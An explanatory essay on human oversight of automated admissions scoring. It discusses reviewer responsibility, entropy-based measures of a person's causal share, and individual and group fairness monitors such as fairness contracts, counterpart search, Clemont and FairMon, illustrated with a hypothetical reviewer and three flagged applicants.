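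The monitor also has power only over individual results, not over the program itself. Biewer and colleagues say that if she finds many problematic cases, she should make sure that the university stops using the program until somebody finds out why. But her job description does not give her that authority. Unless the university adds it, she can be responsible for reporting the pattern but not for the program's continued use.

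Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, what the risks are, how to intervene and what would follow. It can include social or cultural knowledge, without which a person might not recognise some risks, but it does not have to be perfect. Unica lacks this access without a monitor. A monitor gives her much of it for the flagged applicants, but for the others she knows only that there was no alert. She can therefore be responsible for one applicant's result but not another's, even though she signed both letters.

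Self-control means that the reviewer can choose any of the available courses of action and carry it out. Severe lack of sleep, intoxication or a seizure can take it away, and so can the job. Sterz and colleagues imagine somebody who oversees a fleet of self-driving vehicles, where so little happens that any normal person's mind would wander. Such a person may look careless when they could not help it, so they may not deserve blame. Reading thousands of nearly identical rows of numbers probably has the same effect, but a reviewer with only three flagged files does not have this excuse.

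A reviewer has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce the risks while giving due weight to other people's interests. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a racist who oversees university admissions and deliberately overrules the program when it ranks people of colour highly. More ordinary conflicts between goals can have a similar effect. In another of their examples, a manager has to prevent unfairness in hiring and also invite only the best candidates, but the only way to correct an unfairness is to invite people who look weaker on paper. Unica would have this problem if the department judged her by the average test result of the applicants she let through. She may also start agreeing with the program despite having doubts if she has to write a report only when she overrides it.

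### Does effectiveness amount to responsibility?

Sterz and colleagues define moral responsibility by the first three conditions. This gives them a formula:

Effectiveness = moral responsibility + fitting intentions

The formula gives sensible results for the racist overseer. He has the power, the knowledge and the self-control, so he is morally responsible, and he is ineffective only because of what he wants. The formula could also protect reviewers. If a reviewer meant well and her oversight was still ineffective, she must have lacked one of the other three conditions, so she was not morally responsible. By this account, a university cannot admit that its oversight did not work and also blame a reviewer who was trying to do her job.

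But some people who mean well do deserve blame. Suppose the monitor flags an applicant and Unica forgets to open the alert. She wants applicants to be treated fairly, but she does not know that this one has a problem. The definition of epistemic access requires sufficient knowledge, and she has none, so she would not count as responsible. Most people would disagree, since she could have found out with one click.

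One could repair the definition by counting knowledge that a reviewer could easily get. Forgetful Unica would then be responsible, but she would also meet all four conditions and so count as an effective reviewer of a case she overlooked. The definition uses one notion of epistemic access for both effectiveness and responsibility. A reviewer must actually know about an unfair score to correct it, but to be responsible for failing to correct it, she need only have been able to find out.

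It seems better to treat the four conditions as a checklist for designing the job and, when something has gone wrong, to ask separately whether the reviewer could have met the ones she didn't. One could instead keep the formula by saying that a person who forgets to look cannot really have fitting intentions, but that would describe every lapse of memory as a lack of good will.

The conditions can also be met to different degrees, and Sterz and colleagues don't say how much is enough in a given setting. On their account, several people can be responsible for the same risk. If both Unica and the head of admissions knew that the program was treating some applicants unfairly, and either could have acted, neither can use the other's responsibility as an excuse.

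### What it takes to feel responsible

An experiment with a simulated drone suggests that people's feelings of responsibility can differ from the facts. In *Don't blame me*, Faas, Uth and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 274 people who each watched ten forty-second videos of a drone flying by itself. Near the end of each video, the drone ran into a problem, such as strong wind, a broken camera or an obstacle. The participant then saw six possible actions, such as flying higher or landing immediately, and had up to seven seconds to choose one.

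Depending on the group, a simulated AI system let participants select all six actions, four, two or only one, and the rest appeared in grey. In the last video, every action led to a crash. Participants then rated, on a seven-point scale, how strongly they agreed that they were responsible for the crash.

Faas and colleagues found that people who could select only one action felt less responsible for a crash than people who could select two, four or six. They also felt that they had contributed less to the crash and knew less about it. Felt responsibility did not differ significantly among the groups with two, four and six actions, and ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly among any of the groups.

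The same group, which had one option, was the only one that decided more accurately, but this followed from the experiment's design. *Give Me a Choice* (2024), a fuller account of the experiment, explains that the action that saved the drone could always be selected in the nine videos used to measure accuracy, so people with one option could go wrong only by choosing nothing. People with two options instead of six were not significantly more accurate, even though the AI had removed four of the five wrong answers.

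Faas and colleagues conclude that designers can remove ineffective options without necessarily reducing people's sense of responsibility, as long as some meaningful choice remains. They warn designers against pseudo-options, and their data give a further reason to avoid them. Nobody could have prevented the last crash, so even the participants with six options had only pseudo-options in that video. By the condition of causal power, none of them was responsible for the crash, but those with a choice of buttons felt more responsible than those without.

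An employer could exploit this by giving a reviewer both "confirm" and "correct" as options, since she may then feel answerable for the result even if nobody acts on her corrections. The study cannot show how strong the effect would be at work, because it measured the feeling with a single statement about one simulated crash, and its participants were not professional overseers. Another possible explanation for the main result is that people with one option suspected that one of the grey buttons would have saved the drone, and blamed the AI for blocking it.

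### Measuring a person's share

Douer and Meyer, two engineers at Tel Aviv University, propose to calculate how much a person contributes to a system's outcomes. Their calculation uses entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and an outcome that is certain has zero. The entropy H of an outcome is the sum of −p log₂ p over its possible values, where p is the probability of each value.

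Causal responsibility is then the uncertainty about the outcome that remains once everything about the automation is known, divided by the total uncertainty about the outcome:

Resp(Z) = H(Z | Y) / H(Z)

Z is the final outcome, and Y is everything the automation measured, concluded and recommended. The person scores 0 if the recommendation always determines the outcome, since no uncertainty remains, and 1 if the outcome is independent of the automation.

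Take a program that recommends rejection for half of the applicants and admission to the next stage for the other half. The reviewer departs from the recommendation at random in 5 per cent of cases of each type. Half of the applicants still get through overall, so the total uncertainty is one bit. Once we know the recommendation, the outcome follows it with probability 0.95 and departs from it with probability 0.05:

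H(Z | Y) = −0.95 log₂ 0.95 − 0.05 log₂ 0.05 ≈ 0.07 + 0.22 ≈ 0.29

Her causal responsibility is about 0.29. If she departs in only 1 per cent of cases, it is about 0.08.

This reviewer read none of the files. Another who corrected only the 5 per cent of results that were wrong, in the same proportions, would also score 0.29, because the measure depends on how often outcomes depart from the recommendation, not on whether they should have. A reviewer who ignored the program and tossed a coin for each applicant would get the full score of 1. One who reversed every recommendation would score 0, because anybody who knew the recommendation could predict the result, and so would a careful reviewer who checked everything and found no mistakes.

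The calculation also averages over all cases. Suppose half of the applicants pass and Unica corrects two results out of 4,096, one in each direction. Her score is about 0.006, even though she determined the outcome for those two applicants.

A low score isn't enough to establish whether a reviewer deserves blame. A reviewer might score low because she had no way to tell good results from bad, or because she had a monitor and never looked at it. In the first case she has an excuse, but in the second she failed in a duty she could have fulfilled, and her low score is part of the reason to blame her.

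In their own theoretical example, Douer and Meyer assume that the reviewer is rational rather than random, knows how good the automation is and has some information of her own. A weapon system classifies objects as targets or non-targets, and the human can always overrule it. If she and the designers have the same priorities, her causal share falls as the automation gets better at telling the two apart. It drops below 20 per cent once the automation is more than twice as good as she is. In this model, her share is the same whether an attack needs her approval or goes ahead unless she stops it.

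For a single past decision, there are no frequencies to work with. Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, therefore added two other measures. One asks how much the person's own information shaped her view of the situation, compared with what the system told her. A reviewer who has only the score to go on gets 0, which fits van den Hoven's user with no grounds to disagree. The other asks how reasonable her action was, given what she knew:

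Reasonableness = e^U(chosen action) / e^U(best action)

U is the expected benefit of an action, scaled so that the best available action gets 1 and worse ones get less. This helps with random departures, because a reviewer who overturns sound results for no reason will often score badly. But somebody must put numbers on the harm of an unfair rejection and of an undeserved place, and the scores depend on those numbers.

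The paper's opening example shows why reasonableness matters. In 2011, the Swiss bank UBS lost more than two billion dollars through one trader's unauthorised deals. An inquiry found that the bank had not acted on an earlier warning from its risk systems, and the chief executive and two other senior managers resigned. Douer and Meyer ask whether people should always have to resign after ignoring a warning that turns out to be right. Fraud-detection systems produce many false alarms, so ignoring one more may have been reasonable at the time.

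### Do people know how much they contribute?

In Douer and Meyer (2019), *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making*, the two researchers compared the share that their model predicts with the share people actually take and the share they feel they have. (The paper misprints one form of the equation. The numerator should be the joint entropy of the person's choices and the system's classifications, minus the entropy of the classifications.)

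Sixty students played quality inspectors in a factory. In each trial, they saw a rectangle representing an item and decided whether to accept or reject it. Defective items tended to be longer, but the lengths overlapped, so students couldn't be sure which items were defective. A red or green square showed how a classification system had classified the item. For half of the students, the lengths overlapped a lot, which made those students less accurate. Everyone worked with an accurate system and a less accurate one, for 100 trials each, and afterwards answered questions about how much they had contributed.

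| Student | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt responsibility (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Less accurate | Less accurate | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Less accurate | Accurate | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| More accurate | Less accurate | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| More accurate | Accurate | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The four situations rank in the same order in all three columns. The large discrepancy is in the second row, where the less accurate students had the accurate system. They should have left nearly everything to it, but they overestimated their own ability and took almost four times the predicted share. On average, they would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the coloured square. Their extra influence made the results worse, so a high score for causal responsibility is not a goal in itself.

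A second experiment, with 30 students who were all less accurate inspectors, varied the system's priorities. The first system shared the students' priorities. The second was equally good at telling defective items from sound ones but was set to let almost no defective item through, so it showed red in about 80 per cent of trials, and only about half of those items were defective. The students' measured share of responsibility was 85 per cent with the second system and 43 per cent with the first, compared with the model's predictions of 73 and 12 per cent. They also felt more responsible with the second system (4.2 against 2.3).

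These students judged their contribution fairly well, unlike the people who felt responsible for a drone they could not have saved. The students rated their contribution to a whole series of trials, whereas people in the drone study were asked about one crash. The students also had a hundred trials with each system and learned after each one whether they had been right. Unica gets almost no feedback of this kind.

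Even with all that feedback, the students' sense of responsibility depended more on how good they thought the system was than on how much they had contributed. A reviewer whose employer keeps telling her the program is excellent may therefore feel that little depends on her, even in the few cases where her decision settles the result.

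## How can software find unfair treatment for a reviewer to resolve?

Before Unica can resolve an unfair score, a person or program has to find it among the 4,096 scores. A fairness monitor can do this by comparing how the scoring program treats similar people, if someone has defined "similar" in a way a computer can apply.

The best-known definition of unfair treatment comes from *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011). The paper discusses an online advertising network that tracked people's browsing and sorted them into 66 market segments, which Capital One used to decide which credit card to show them. To stop companies from steering minorities towards worse offers, Dwork and colleagues proposed giving every pair of people a distance between 0 and 1 that expresses how different they are for the purpose at hand. The difference in their treatment must not exceed this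 distance. If one person has a 60 per cent chance of seeing the good card, someone at a distance of 0.02 from them must have a chance of between 58 and 62 per cent.

Mathematicians call this kind of rule a Lipschitz condition. Biewer and colleagues state it for a program that calculates scores:

difference between the scores ≤ L × distance between the applicants

Somebody has to choose the constant L. If L is 100, the scores of two applicants at a distance of 0.02 may differ by at most 2 points. A program can meet this condition and still be useless, for example by giving everybody the same score.

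### Why one constant is not enough

Biewer and colleagues find three limitations of the Lipschitz condition. One is that the permitted difference must grow in strict proportion to the distance. Their example is an invented hiring program that combines five marks, one of them for special skills, into an overall score between 0 and 1. The job requires a minimum level of skills, so the score jumps slightly at that minimum. A candidate with a skills mark of 0.20 scores 0.53, and an otherwise identical candidate with a mark of 0.19 scores 0.50. Biewer and colleagues consider such a small jump normal, but the distance between the two candidates is only about 0.0045, so L must be at least 6.7 to allow the jump.

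In a second version of the program, a candidate with a skills mark of 0.20 scores 0.67, and one with a mark of 0.13 scores 0.49. The paper treats this gap of 0.18 as unfair, but the condition allows it. The distance between the candidates is now 0.031, so with L at 6.7 their scores may differ by up to 0.21. Any L small enough to forbid this gap would also forbid the harmless one.

Another limit is that the condition covers every pair of inputs the program could receive, including pairs that describe people who could not exist. Even for plausible people, unfair treatment that the program would give but never does is a threat and not yet a harm. Unica needs to know whether the program treated the people who actually applied fairly.

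The last limit is time. To check one applicant's score, the university might have to compare it with the score for every other possible input. For a program with many inputs, that could take longer than the admissions round.

### The fairness contract

Biewer and colleagues replace the constant with what they call a fairness contract. It has three parts: a function that measures the distance between two inputs, a function that measures the distance between two outputs, and a function f that converts an input distance into the largest permitted output distance. A program is "func-fair" for a set of real applicants if it keeps within the limit whenever one compares any of them with any possible input:

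output distance ≤ f(input distance)

The Lipschitz condition is the special case in which f multiplies the distance by L and the set contains every possible input. *Taming the AI Monster*, in which Baum, Biewer and colleagues restate the proposal more briefly, calls func-fairness "individual fairness". It adds that func-fairness properly measures individual fairness only if the contract suits the context.

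For the hiring program, Biewer and colleagues suggest a function f that multiplies the distance by 8 up to 0.01, by 4 from there to 0.1 and by 2 beyond that, and always adds 0.001. This permits the small jump and forbids the large one. However, two candidates at a distance of 0.010 may differ by 0.081, while two at a distance of 0.012 may differ by only 0.049. A gap of 0.06 would be fair between the more similar pair and unfair between the less similar one. The function was meant only as an illustration, but it shows how easily a contract can contain a rule that nobody would defend. A university could avoid this problem by requiring that the limit never fall as the distance grows.

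### Why the monitor invents people

Biewer and colleagues object that checking the score of Alexa, one of Unica's applicants, by comparing her with the other 4,095 makes her protection a matter of luck. If the program marks her down because of her university's place in the ranking, the comparison reveals this only if someone with similar results from a slightly different university also applied. Unica is also looking for any unfairness towards Alexa, whether or not a real rival benefited from it.

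Their monitor therefore generates counterparts, hypothetical applicants whose data it feeds into the scoring program. Some will be implausible, such as an applicant with perfect grades and a test result of zero. Biewer and colleagues accept this because they expect a competent reviewer to spot implausible counterparts, but she has no way to notice unfairness that the monitor never shows her. That is reasonable as long as such alerts are few, because Unica would soon learn to dismiss alerts unread if most counterparts were absurd.

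Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, present Clemont, a tool that stores all past decisions and compares each new one with them. If similar people received clearly different results, it lists every earlier case that conflicts with the new one for human experts to examine. In tests on standard fairness data sets and image collections, Clemont found conflicts in all but a few cases. Training a model to be fair or robust reduced the conflicts but did not reliably remove them. Each check took between a fraction of a second and a few seconds, even for a model with more than 350 million parameters.

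Clemont has two advantages over generating counterparts. It only needs to observe the program in use, while the monitor of Biewer and colleagues must be able to run the program on invented data, which a supplier might not allow. Also, if Clemont reports no conflict, no two people so far have received treatment that breaks the rule. However, it cannot find unfairness towards an applicant who is not similar to any other. The university could use both methods, since comparing all its applicants with each other involves only about 8.4 million pairs.

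### One pair, worked through

Suppose the scores run from 0 to 100 and the university has chosen this function:

f(d) = 5 + 100d

The monitor measures the distance between two applicants by converting the university ranking, the grade average and the test result to scales from 0 to 1 and averaging the three differences. For an applicant called Mira, who has a score of 48, it generates a counterpart with the same grades and test result, whose university is six places away from hers in a ranking of 100. The only difference is 0.06 in the ranking, so the distance is 0.02, and their scores may differ by up to 5 + 2 = 7 points.

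The program gives the counterpart 69, which is 21 points more than Mira. The fairness score is the permitted difference minus the actual one:

fairness score = f(input distance) − output distance = 7 − 21 = −14

To make results comparable, the monitor divides the fairness score by the limit:

normalised fairness score = −14 / 7 = −2

A normalised score of 1 means both received the same score, and 0 means the difference equals the limit. In general, −n means the difference is n + 1 times the limit, so −2 means it is three times the limit. If the counterpart had scored 51, the fairness score would have been 7 − 3 = 4 and the normalised score about 0.57.

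### How the search works

The monitor has to find the counterpart that makes the program look worst. It does this by trial and error, using a technique called simulated annealing:

1. Start with a copy of Mira. The distance is zero and so is the difference in scores, so the fairness score is f(0), which is 5.
2. Propose a new counterpart, for instance by changing the copy's test result a little.
3. Run the scoring program on the new counterpart and calculate the fairness score.
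4. If this is the lowest fairness score so far, record it together with the counterpart.
5. Decide whether to continue from the new counterpart or the previous one, then go back to step 2.
6. When the time is up, report the lowest fairness score and the counterpart that produced it.

In step 5, the search always moves to the new counterpart if its fairness score is lower. If the score is higher by x, the search moves there with probability e^(−βx), where β is a number set in advance. With β = 0.5, a counterpart whose fairness score is 2 points higher has a 37 per cent chance of becoming the new starting point. Without these moves to higher scores, the search could get stuck at a counterpart whose immediate neighbours all have higher scores, even though a much less fair case lies further away.

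The procedure searches for the lowest fairness score without first dividing by the limit, which affects what the reviewer sees. Suppose Mira also has a counterpart at a distance of 0.2 whose score differs from hers by 40 points. The limit at that distance is 25, so the fairness score is −15, or −0.6 when normalised. Her near-twin has a fairness score of −14, or −2 when normalised, and that difference in treatment is much harder to explain. Because −15 is lower than −14, the monitor would report the less similar person and discard the near-twin. Searching for the lowest normalised score would avoid this.

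### What an alert proves

Biewer and colleagues prove that a program has violated the contract whenever the search returns a negative score, because the counterpart is itself the evidence. Anybody who doubts the alert can enter both sets of data and subtract one score from the other.

A positive score does not prove that the program kept to the contract. It means only that the search found no violation in the time it had. The same group's work on diesel cars shows both outcomes. They used a related search, limited to 3,000 attempts, to look for ways of driving that would make a car emit far more nitrogen oxides than in the official test. For an Audi from 2020, they found one with predicted emissions of 182 milligrams per kilometre, beyond what their contract allowed. For its 2021 successor, a hundred runs of the search found no violation. The second car may be clean, or the search may have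 missed the right pattern. (Both results rest on emissions predicted from recorded trips, and nobody had yet driven the suspicious pattern on a test stand.)

Unica's program is so simple that the university could check every possible applicant instead of searching at random. If the ranking has 100 places, grade averages run from 1.0 to 4.0 in steps of 0.1 and test results are whole percentages, only 313,100 different applicants are possible. At a thousand scores a second, the program could score them all in just over five minutes, and a computer could then compare every real applicant with every possible one. If this check raised no alert, that would prove that the program is func-fair for this year's applicants. Random search becomes necessary when a program uses, say, thirty pieces of information, because there are then too many possible applicants to check.

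Even a negative score is weaker evidence if the program is inconsistent. The definition assumes a deterministic program, which always gives the same input the same score. A language model that grades application letters might give the same letter 62 in the morning and 70 in the afternoon, so a gap between an applicant's score and her counterpart's could be due to chance. The original condition of Dwork and colleagues can account for chance because it compares probabilities, but the university would have to grade each letter many times to apply it.

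### Who writes the contract?

A violation of the contract matters only if the contract is a good one. Suppose two applicants differ by six ranking places and 8 points. If the three pieces of data count equally, the limit is 7 points and the monitor raises an alert. If the ranking counts for two-thirds of the distance, the distance rises to 0.04 and the limit to 9, so the monitor raises no alert. The program and the applicants are the same in both cases, so whether there is an alert depends on how much weight the university gives the ranking.

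Biewer and colleagues offer no standard contract and call the search for suitable ones an open research problem. Developers, public authorities and certifiers may all have a moral duty to make sure the contract is well chosen. Biewer and colleagues also warn against fitting the contract to particular applicants, because the monitor would then introduce new unfairness.

An organisation that writes its own contract may be tempted to choose an f so generous that it never produces an alert. Dwork and colleagues wanted to leave companies free to pursue their own interests without having to trust them, so they expected the measure of similarity to come from outside, such as from a regulator or a civil rights organisation. The measure should be public and open to continual revision. They admitted that finding it was one of the most challenging parts of their proposal, and that in practice it would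 be society's best current approximation.

The data may not contain what the measure needs. According to *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018), in many realistic settings the right measure will not be a simple function of the data the program has about people. If one of two applicants with identical grades worked nights to pay for her degree, the two may not be similar in the relevant sense, but no formula applied to Unica's three numbers can tell them apart. *Providing a Philosophical Critique and Guidance of Fairness Metrics* (2021) also asks where the measure is supposed to come from, and mentions a proposal by computer scientist Christina Ilvento to include a human arbiter. If the university adopted this proposal, human judgement would enter the process twice, when somebody decides which applicants are alike and when Unica examines an alert.

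### What the monitor cannot see

The monitor compares data about people, and the data can misrepresent them. If a clerk types Mira's grade average as 2.9 instead of 3.9, the monitor will compare her with other people who have about 2.9 and find nothing wrong. It will also find nothing wrong if the standardised test puts some applicants at a disadvantage, because their low results look like any other low results.

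The monitor also misses differences in acceptance rates between groups, which can arise even when a program treats similar people alike. Dwork and colleagues showed that treating similar people alike guarantees roughly equal outcomes for two groups if and only if the groups are close together, meaning that changing the members of one group only a little, on average, would make it look like the other.

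The normalised score may make it even easier to mistake the absence of an alert for proof of fairness. Biewer and colleagues describe a score of 1 as "as fair as possible". A reviewer who sees 0.9 next to a name could easily take it as such proof, when it is only the lowest score found before the search ran out of time. Displaying "no violation found in 3,000 attempts" would be less likely to mislead her.

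Biewer and colleagues suggest limiting access to the results. A counterpart shows which small change to an application would raise its score, so applicants who saw theirs could game the system. But limiting access conflicts with an applicant's interest in knowing why she failed. The risk of gaming depends on which data the counterpart changes, since an applicant could retake a test but can't change which university she graduated from. The university she is applying to could reduce the conflict by disclosing counterparts only after the round is over, but next year's applicants might still learn from them.

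The hiring program, like the admissions case, is a toy example, and neither tests the monitor on real applicants.

### Watching groups over time

Other monitors look for unequal treatment of groups. The simplest requirement they check is demographic parity, which means that the acceptance rates of two groups differ by no more than a set amount. A monitor can keep a running count for each group and raise an alarm when the gap exceeds that amount.

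The hard part is deciding what a gap means. In the earlier example, 50 of 500 women and 100 of 500 men passed the threshold, a gap of 10 percentage points. No statistics are needed to establish the gap among these thousand people, but it doesn't show whether the program would keep producing one. *Algorithmic Fairness: A Runtime Perspective* (2025) makes the general point that a monitor can easily check the fairness of past decisions without assumptions about how the world works, but needs such assumptions to check fairness in the long run.

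Henzinger, Karimi and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring of Static Fairness*, built monitors for the long-run question. They assume that the events follow fixed but unknown probabilities. After each decision, the monitor updates its estimate of the gap and a margin of error. If it can observe everything relevant, the margin is

√( r² / (2t) × ln(2/δ) )

Here r is the width of the range in which the result can lie, t is the number of observations, and δ is the accepted chance of being wrong. A gap between two rates lies between −1 and 1, so r is 2. With 500 observations from each group and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.12. The estimate for the example is then 10 percentage points, give or take 12, so the monitor cannot yet rule out that the program treats the groups equally. The formula is cautious because it has to hold whatever the rates are, and an ordinary significance test would already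 find this gap statistically significant.

If someone checks the gap every day, a margin that has a 95 per cent chance of being right on any given day will eventually be wrong, possibly on the day of the alarm. Henzinger and colleagues therefore also offer a wider margin that has a 95 per cent chance of being right on all days together. The wider margin is appropriate if a single alarm is enough to make the university suspend its program.

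The monitors were tested on simulated bank loans and college admissions. The college test measured how much qualified students had to spend, for instance on private tuition, to reach the required grade. The estimates centred on the true values, and each update took between 13 and 54 millionths of a second on average. The results were much worse when the monitor lacked some of the data. In a version of the loan example that hid applicants' credit scores, it would have needed about a trillion decisions to reduce the margin for demographic parity to 0.1, partly because it had to use a very pessimistic assumption about how long past events influence later ones.

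### False alarms, and alarms that come late

In the first days of an admissions round, a group's acceptance rate can jump from 0 to 50 per cent with one decision. Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues (2025), in *Stream-Based Monitoring of Algorithmic Fairness*, dampen such jumps by mixing in a number of imaginary earlier cases:

estimated rate = (accepted + p × k) / (applicants + k)

Here p is the rate we expect before seeing any cases, and k is how many imaginary cases that expectation counts as. With p = 0.5 and k = 24, the estimate after two rejections is 12/26, or 46 per cent, instead of zero. The imaginary cases matter less as real ones accumulate.

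A test of these settings used a simulated company that accepted half of the men and a fifth of the women, with an alarm threshold of 10 percentage points. The monitor raised alarms continually from about the 85th time step. It raised none for a company that accepted half of each group.

A second simulation distributed places in university seminars, with a hundred applicants in each of 2,000 rounds. The number of alarms depended heavily on the settings. With k = 80 and a threshold of 10 points, distributing places at random produced 187 times as many alarms as a method designed to equalise acceptance rates, but with k = 30 it produced only about six times as many. A random draw favours neither sex, so its alarms come from luck in small rounds. A reviewer who receives an alarm has to consider luck before she concludes that the program is unfair.

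Baumeister and colleagues also replayed real data from COMPAS, a program that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. ProPublica had examined its predictions for Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, and found that it wrongly rated black defendants as high-risk more often than white ones. COMPAS predicts reoffending over a two-year period, so its errors can't be counted until two years after each prediction. Once the first two years had passed, the monitor detected the disparity in less than a month.

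Baumeister and colleagues think the two-year wait matters little because such software stays in use for a long time. But that does not help the defendants whom COMPAS assessed in the meantime. An admissions office would have to wait even longer, since it takes years to find out who succeeds in a PhD, and it would never find out for the applicants it rejected. The office can compare women's and men's acceptance rates immediately, but it may never be able to compare how often the software underestimates each group.

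The same group later turned this work into a tool with a graphical display. *FairMon* (Baumeister, Finkbeiner and colleagues, 2026) lets users write a requirement such as demographic parity in one line, follow the rates on live charts and see each violation as a red bar. It reduced one half of the COMPAS check from 30 lines of code to 13.

They also used FairMon on the European Union's public database of content moderation decisions, where large platforms must give reasons for each decision. In December 2025, software alone consistently made more than 90 per cent of the Google Play Store's moderation decisions about Italian and English content. For German content, the share varied widely and often fell below 80 per cent, but it came close to 100 per cent at weekends.

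Baumeister and colleagues suggest that differences between languages may reflect a shortage of moderators who speak them. The weekend pattern would also fit a team of German-speaking moderators who work from Monday to Friday. The chart shows how often people took part, not whether they decided better than the software. It does show that outsiders can monitor the share of a company's decisions that involve people if the law makes the company publish enough data.

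### What a reviewer can do with each alarm

A flag from the case-level monitor gives Unica a name, a counterpart and a difference in scores. She can open the file and decide the case the same day. But she cannot tell from one flag whether the program made an isolated mistake or makes the same one every year.

By contrast, a group-level alarm that women pass at half the rate of men gives the reviewer reason to suspect the program, the threshold or the data, but no particular file to correct. In the example, 50 more women would have to pass to equalise the rates, and the alarm does not identify them. The alarm is more useful to somebody who can change or suspend the program.

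The gap may also have an innocent explanation. If women apply more often to research groups with few places, their overall acceptance rate will be lower even if each research group accepts women and men at the same rate. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox. A monitor can allow for it by comparing rates within each research group, but someone has to decide beforehand which factors can justify a gap. In this respect, group-level monitors depend on human choices as much as the fairness contract does.

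The two kinds of monitor also need different data. As Gupta and colleagues point out, a monitor that compares individuals has to keep all past decisions, while one that compares groups can discard them and keep a few totals. But the group-level monitor has to know who belongs to which group. A university that does not record its applicants' ethnicity cannot monitor acceptance rates by ethnicity, but it can still find that Alexa and her counterpart received very different scores.

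Biewer and colleagues suggest that the university could connect the two levels by logging the case-level monitor's results and later checking whether some groups receive unfair scores more often than others. An analyst could do this with data on gender or ethnicity that neither the scoring program nor Unica ever has access to. With three flags among 4,096 applicants, however, a single round would reveal very little, and the university would probably need several years of results to find a pattern.

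## What must a reviewer do and know to resolve a detected unfairness?

To resolve an unfairness the monitor has detected, Unica has to judge whether the difference in scores is unjustified, correct the outcome if it is, and act on the cause. Biewer and colleagues describe how she deals with the three applicants the monitor flags out of 4,096.

### Alexa, John and Eugene

Alexa has a low score, so Unica would normally reject her. Her counterpart, called Syntbad, has the same grades and test result, and his university ranks immediately below hers in the official ranking, but he scores high enough to go through. Unica does some research and finds that most students at Alexa's university are people of colour, which is not true of Syntbad's. Biewer and colleagues conclude that the monitor has helped Unica find an unfair score and possibly racial discrimination. They do not say what she decides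 about Alexa's application.

John has an average score, which is enough to reach the next stage, while his counterpart, Synclair, scores much lower. Unica opens John's file and finds an infamous online university, a grade average of 1.8 and a test result of 13 per cent. She decides he is unlikely to succeed and rejects him. According to the authors, she has caught a fault that would have worked in his favour.

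Eugene has a top score, while his counterpart, Syna, has an average one. Unica suspects that the program overrated Eugene. He would advance with either score, so she makes no change.

### Which of the two scores is wrong?

Unica cannot tell from the alert whether Alexa's score is too low or Syntbad's is too high. If Syntbad's is too high, the program has treated Alexa like most other people, and raising her score would give her an advantage over them.

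She can find out by running the program on more invented applicants. Suppose Alexa's university ranks 40th and Syntbad's 41st, she scores 45 and he scores 70, and the threshold is 60. Unica enters Alexa's grades and test result seven times, each time with a different university. She might see either of these patterns:

| University's place | 37 | 38 | 39 | 40 (Alexa) | 41 (Syntbad) | 42 | 43 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
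| Alexa's score is out of line | 72 | 71 | 71 | 45 | 70 | 70 | 69 |
| Syntbad's score is out of line | 47 | 46 | 46 | 45 | 70 | 44 | 44 |

The upper row would support Alexa, but it would show only that her score does not fit with its neighbours. All seven scores could still be wrong, for instance if the program gives the ranking too much weight.

A program that receives only a university's place in a ranking can still single out one university, because each place belongs to only one. The program may have learned to penalize 40th place from a few former students of the university in that place who dropped out. If the ranking changes next year, the penalty will fall on whichever university is 40th then.

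John needs the same check. The monitor reports only the counterpart with the lowest fairness score, so John could have another counterpart who scores far above him and whose fairness score is only slightly better. If Unica saw both, she would know the program is erratic for applicants like John, but she would have no reason yet to move him down instead of up.

She therefore needs to form her own view of his application, which requires knowing what the numbers mean. A grade average of 1.8 is poor on the American scale, where 4.0 is the best, but good on the German scale, where 1.0 is the best. Biewer and colleagues, who work in Germany but modelled their example on a program from Texas, do not say which scale John's grade is on. If it is a German grade and the program treated it as an American one, his score may even be too low. The test result would still count against him, but a person with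 good grades and one terrible result might have been ill that day.

Unica also treats the two universities differently. She looks into Alexa's and ends up distrusting the score, but she takes the bad reputation of John's online university as evidence against him. The university may deserve its reputation, but she should still check. Otherwise she is marking John down for where he studied, as she suspects the program of doing to Alexa.

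Whether Unica can safely leave Eugene's score alone depends on the next stage. If somebody reads every remaining application without seeing the scores, his high score harms nobody. But suppose the department interviews the 200 highest-scoring applicants. Eugene has 95 and should have had 65, and the applicant in 201st place has 71. The authors are right that the mistake makes no difference to Eugene, but it takes an interview from that applicant, who has a better claim to it. Unica could prevent this by marking Eugene's score as unreliable and asking the department to read his file before it draws up the list.

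### From the alert to a decision

Unica should first ask whether the counterpart could be a real person. Syntbad could be, since he differs from Alexa by one place in a ranking. If he could not be, Alexa's score might still be unfair, because the monitor could have missed a realistic counterpart. Unica should therefore rerun the search without impossible combinations of grades and test results before closing such a case.

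If the counterpart is plausible and the applicant's score is the one out of line, Unica has to look for a reason that justifies the difference. The reason must bear on what the score is meant to predict, here success as a doctoral student. It must also be big enough to justify the size of the gap. If Alexa's university does not require a thesis, that might justify a gap of 5 points but hardly one of 25. Unica must also be willing to apply the reason to everybody, so a missing thesis has to count against every applicant without one.

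She also has to distinguish a reason that justifies a score from one that only explains it. Suppose the developers tell her that six of the eight students who came from Alexa's university left without a degree. That would explain Alexa's score of 45. But eight students are a small sample, and the six may have left because they had no funding or because the department treated them badly. Alexa would then have a lower score because of the department's failings. The program is meant to predict, and its prediction could be accurate whatever made the students leave. That is some reason to use the score, but accuracy doesn't settle whether the university may use eight other students' outcomes against an applicant whose own results match Syntbad's.

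If Unica finds no good reason, she can give Alexa about 70 points, like her neighbours in the ranking, and let her through. When Unica is unsure, as she often will be, she should let the applicant through as long as the next stage has room. If the applicant is weak, somebody has to read one more file, but a good applicant who is rejected may lose a year or a career.

By that rule, John should have stayed in, at least until he had answered a question about his grades. Unica doesn't need to warn an applicant before making a correction in his favour. But before she overrules a score that would have let him through, she should write to him, because he may know something about the test result that nobody else does.

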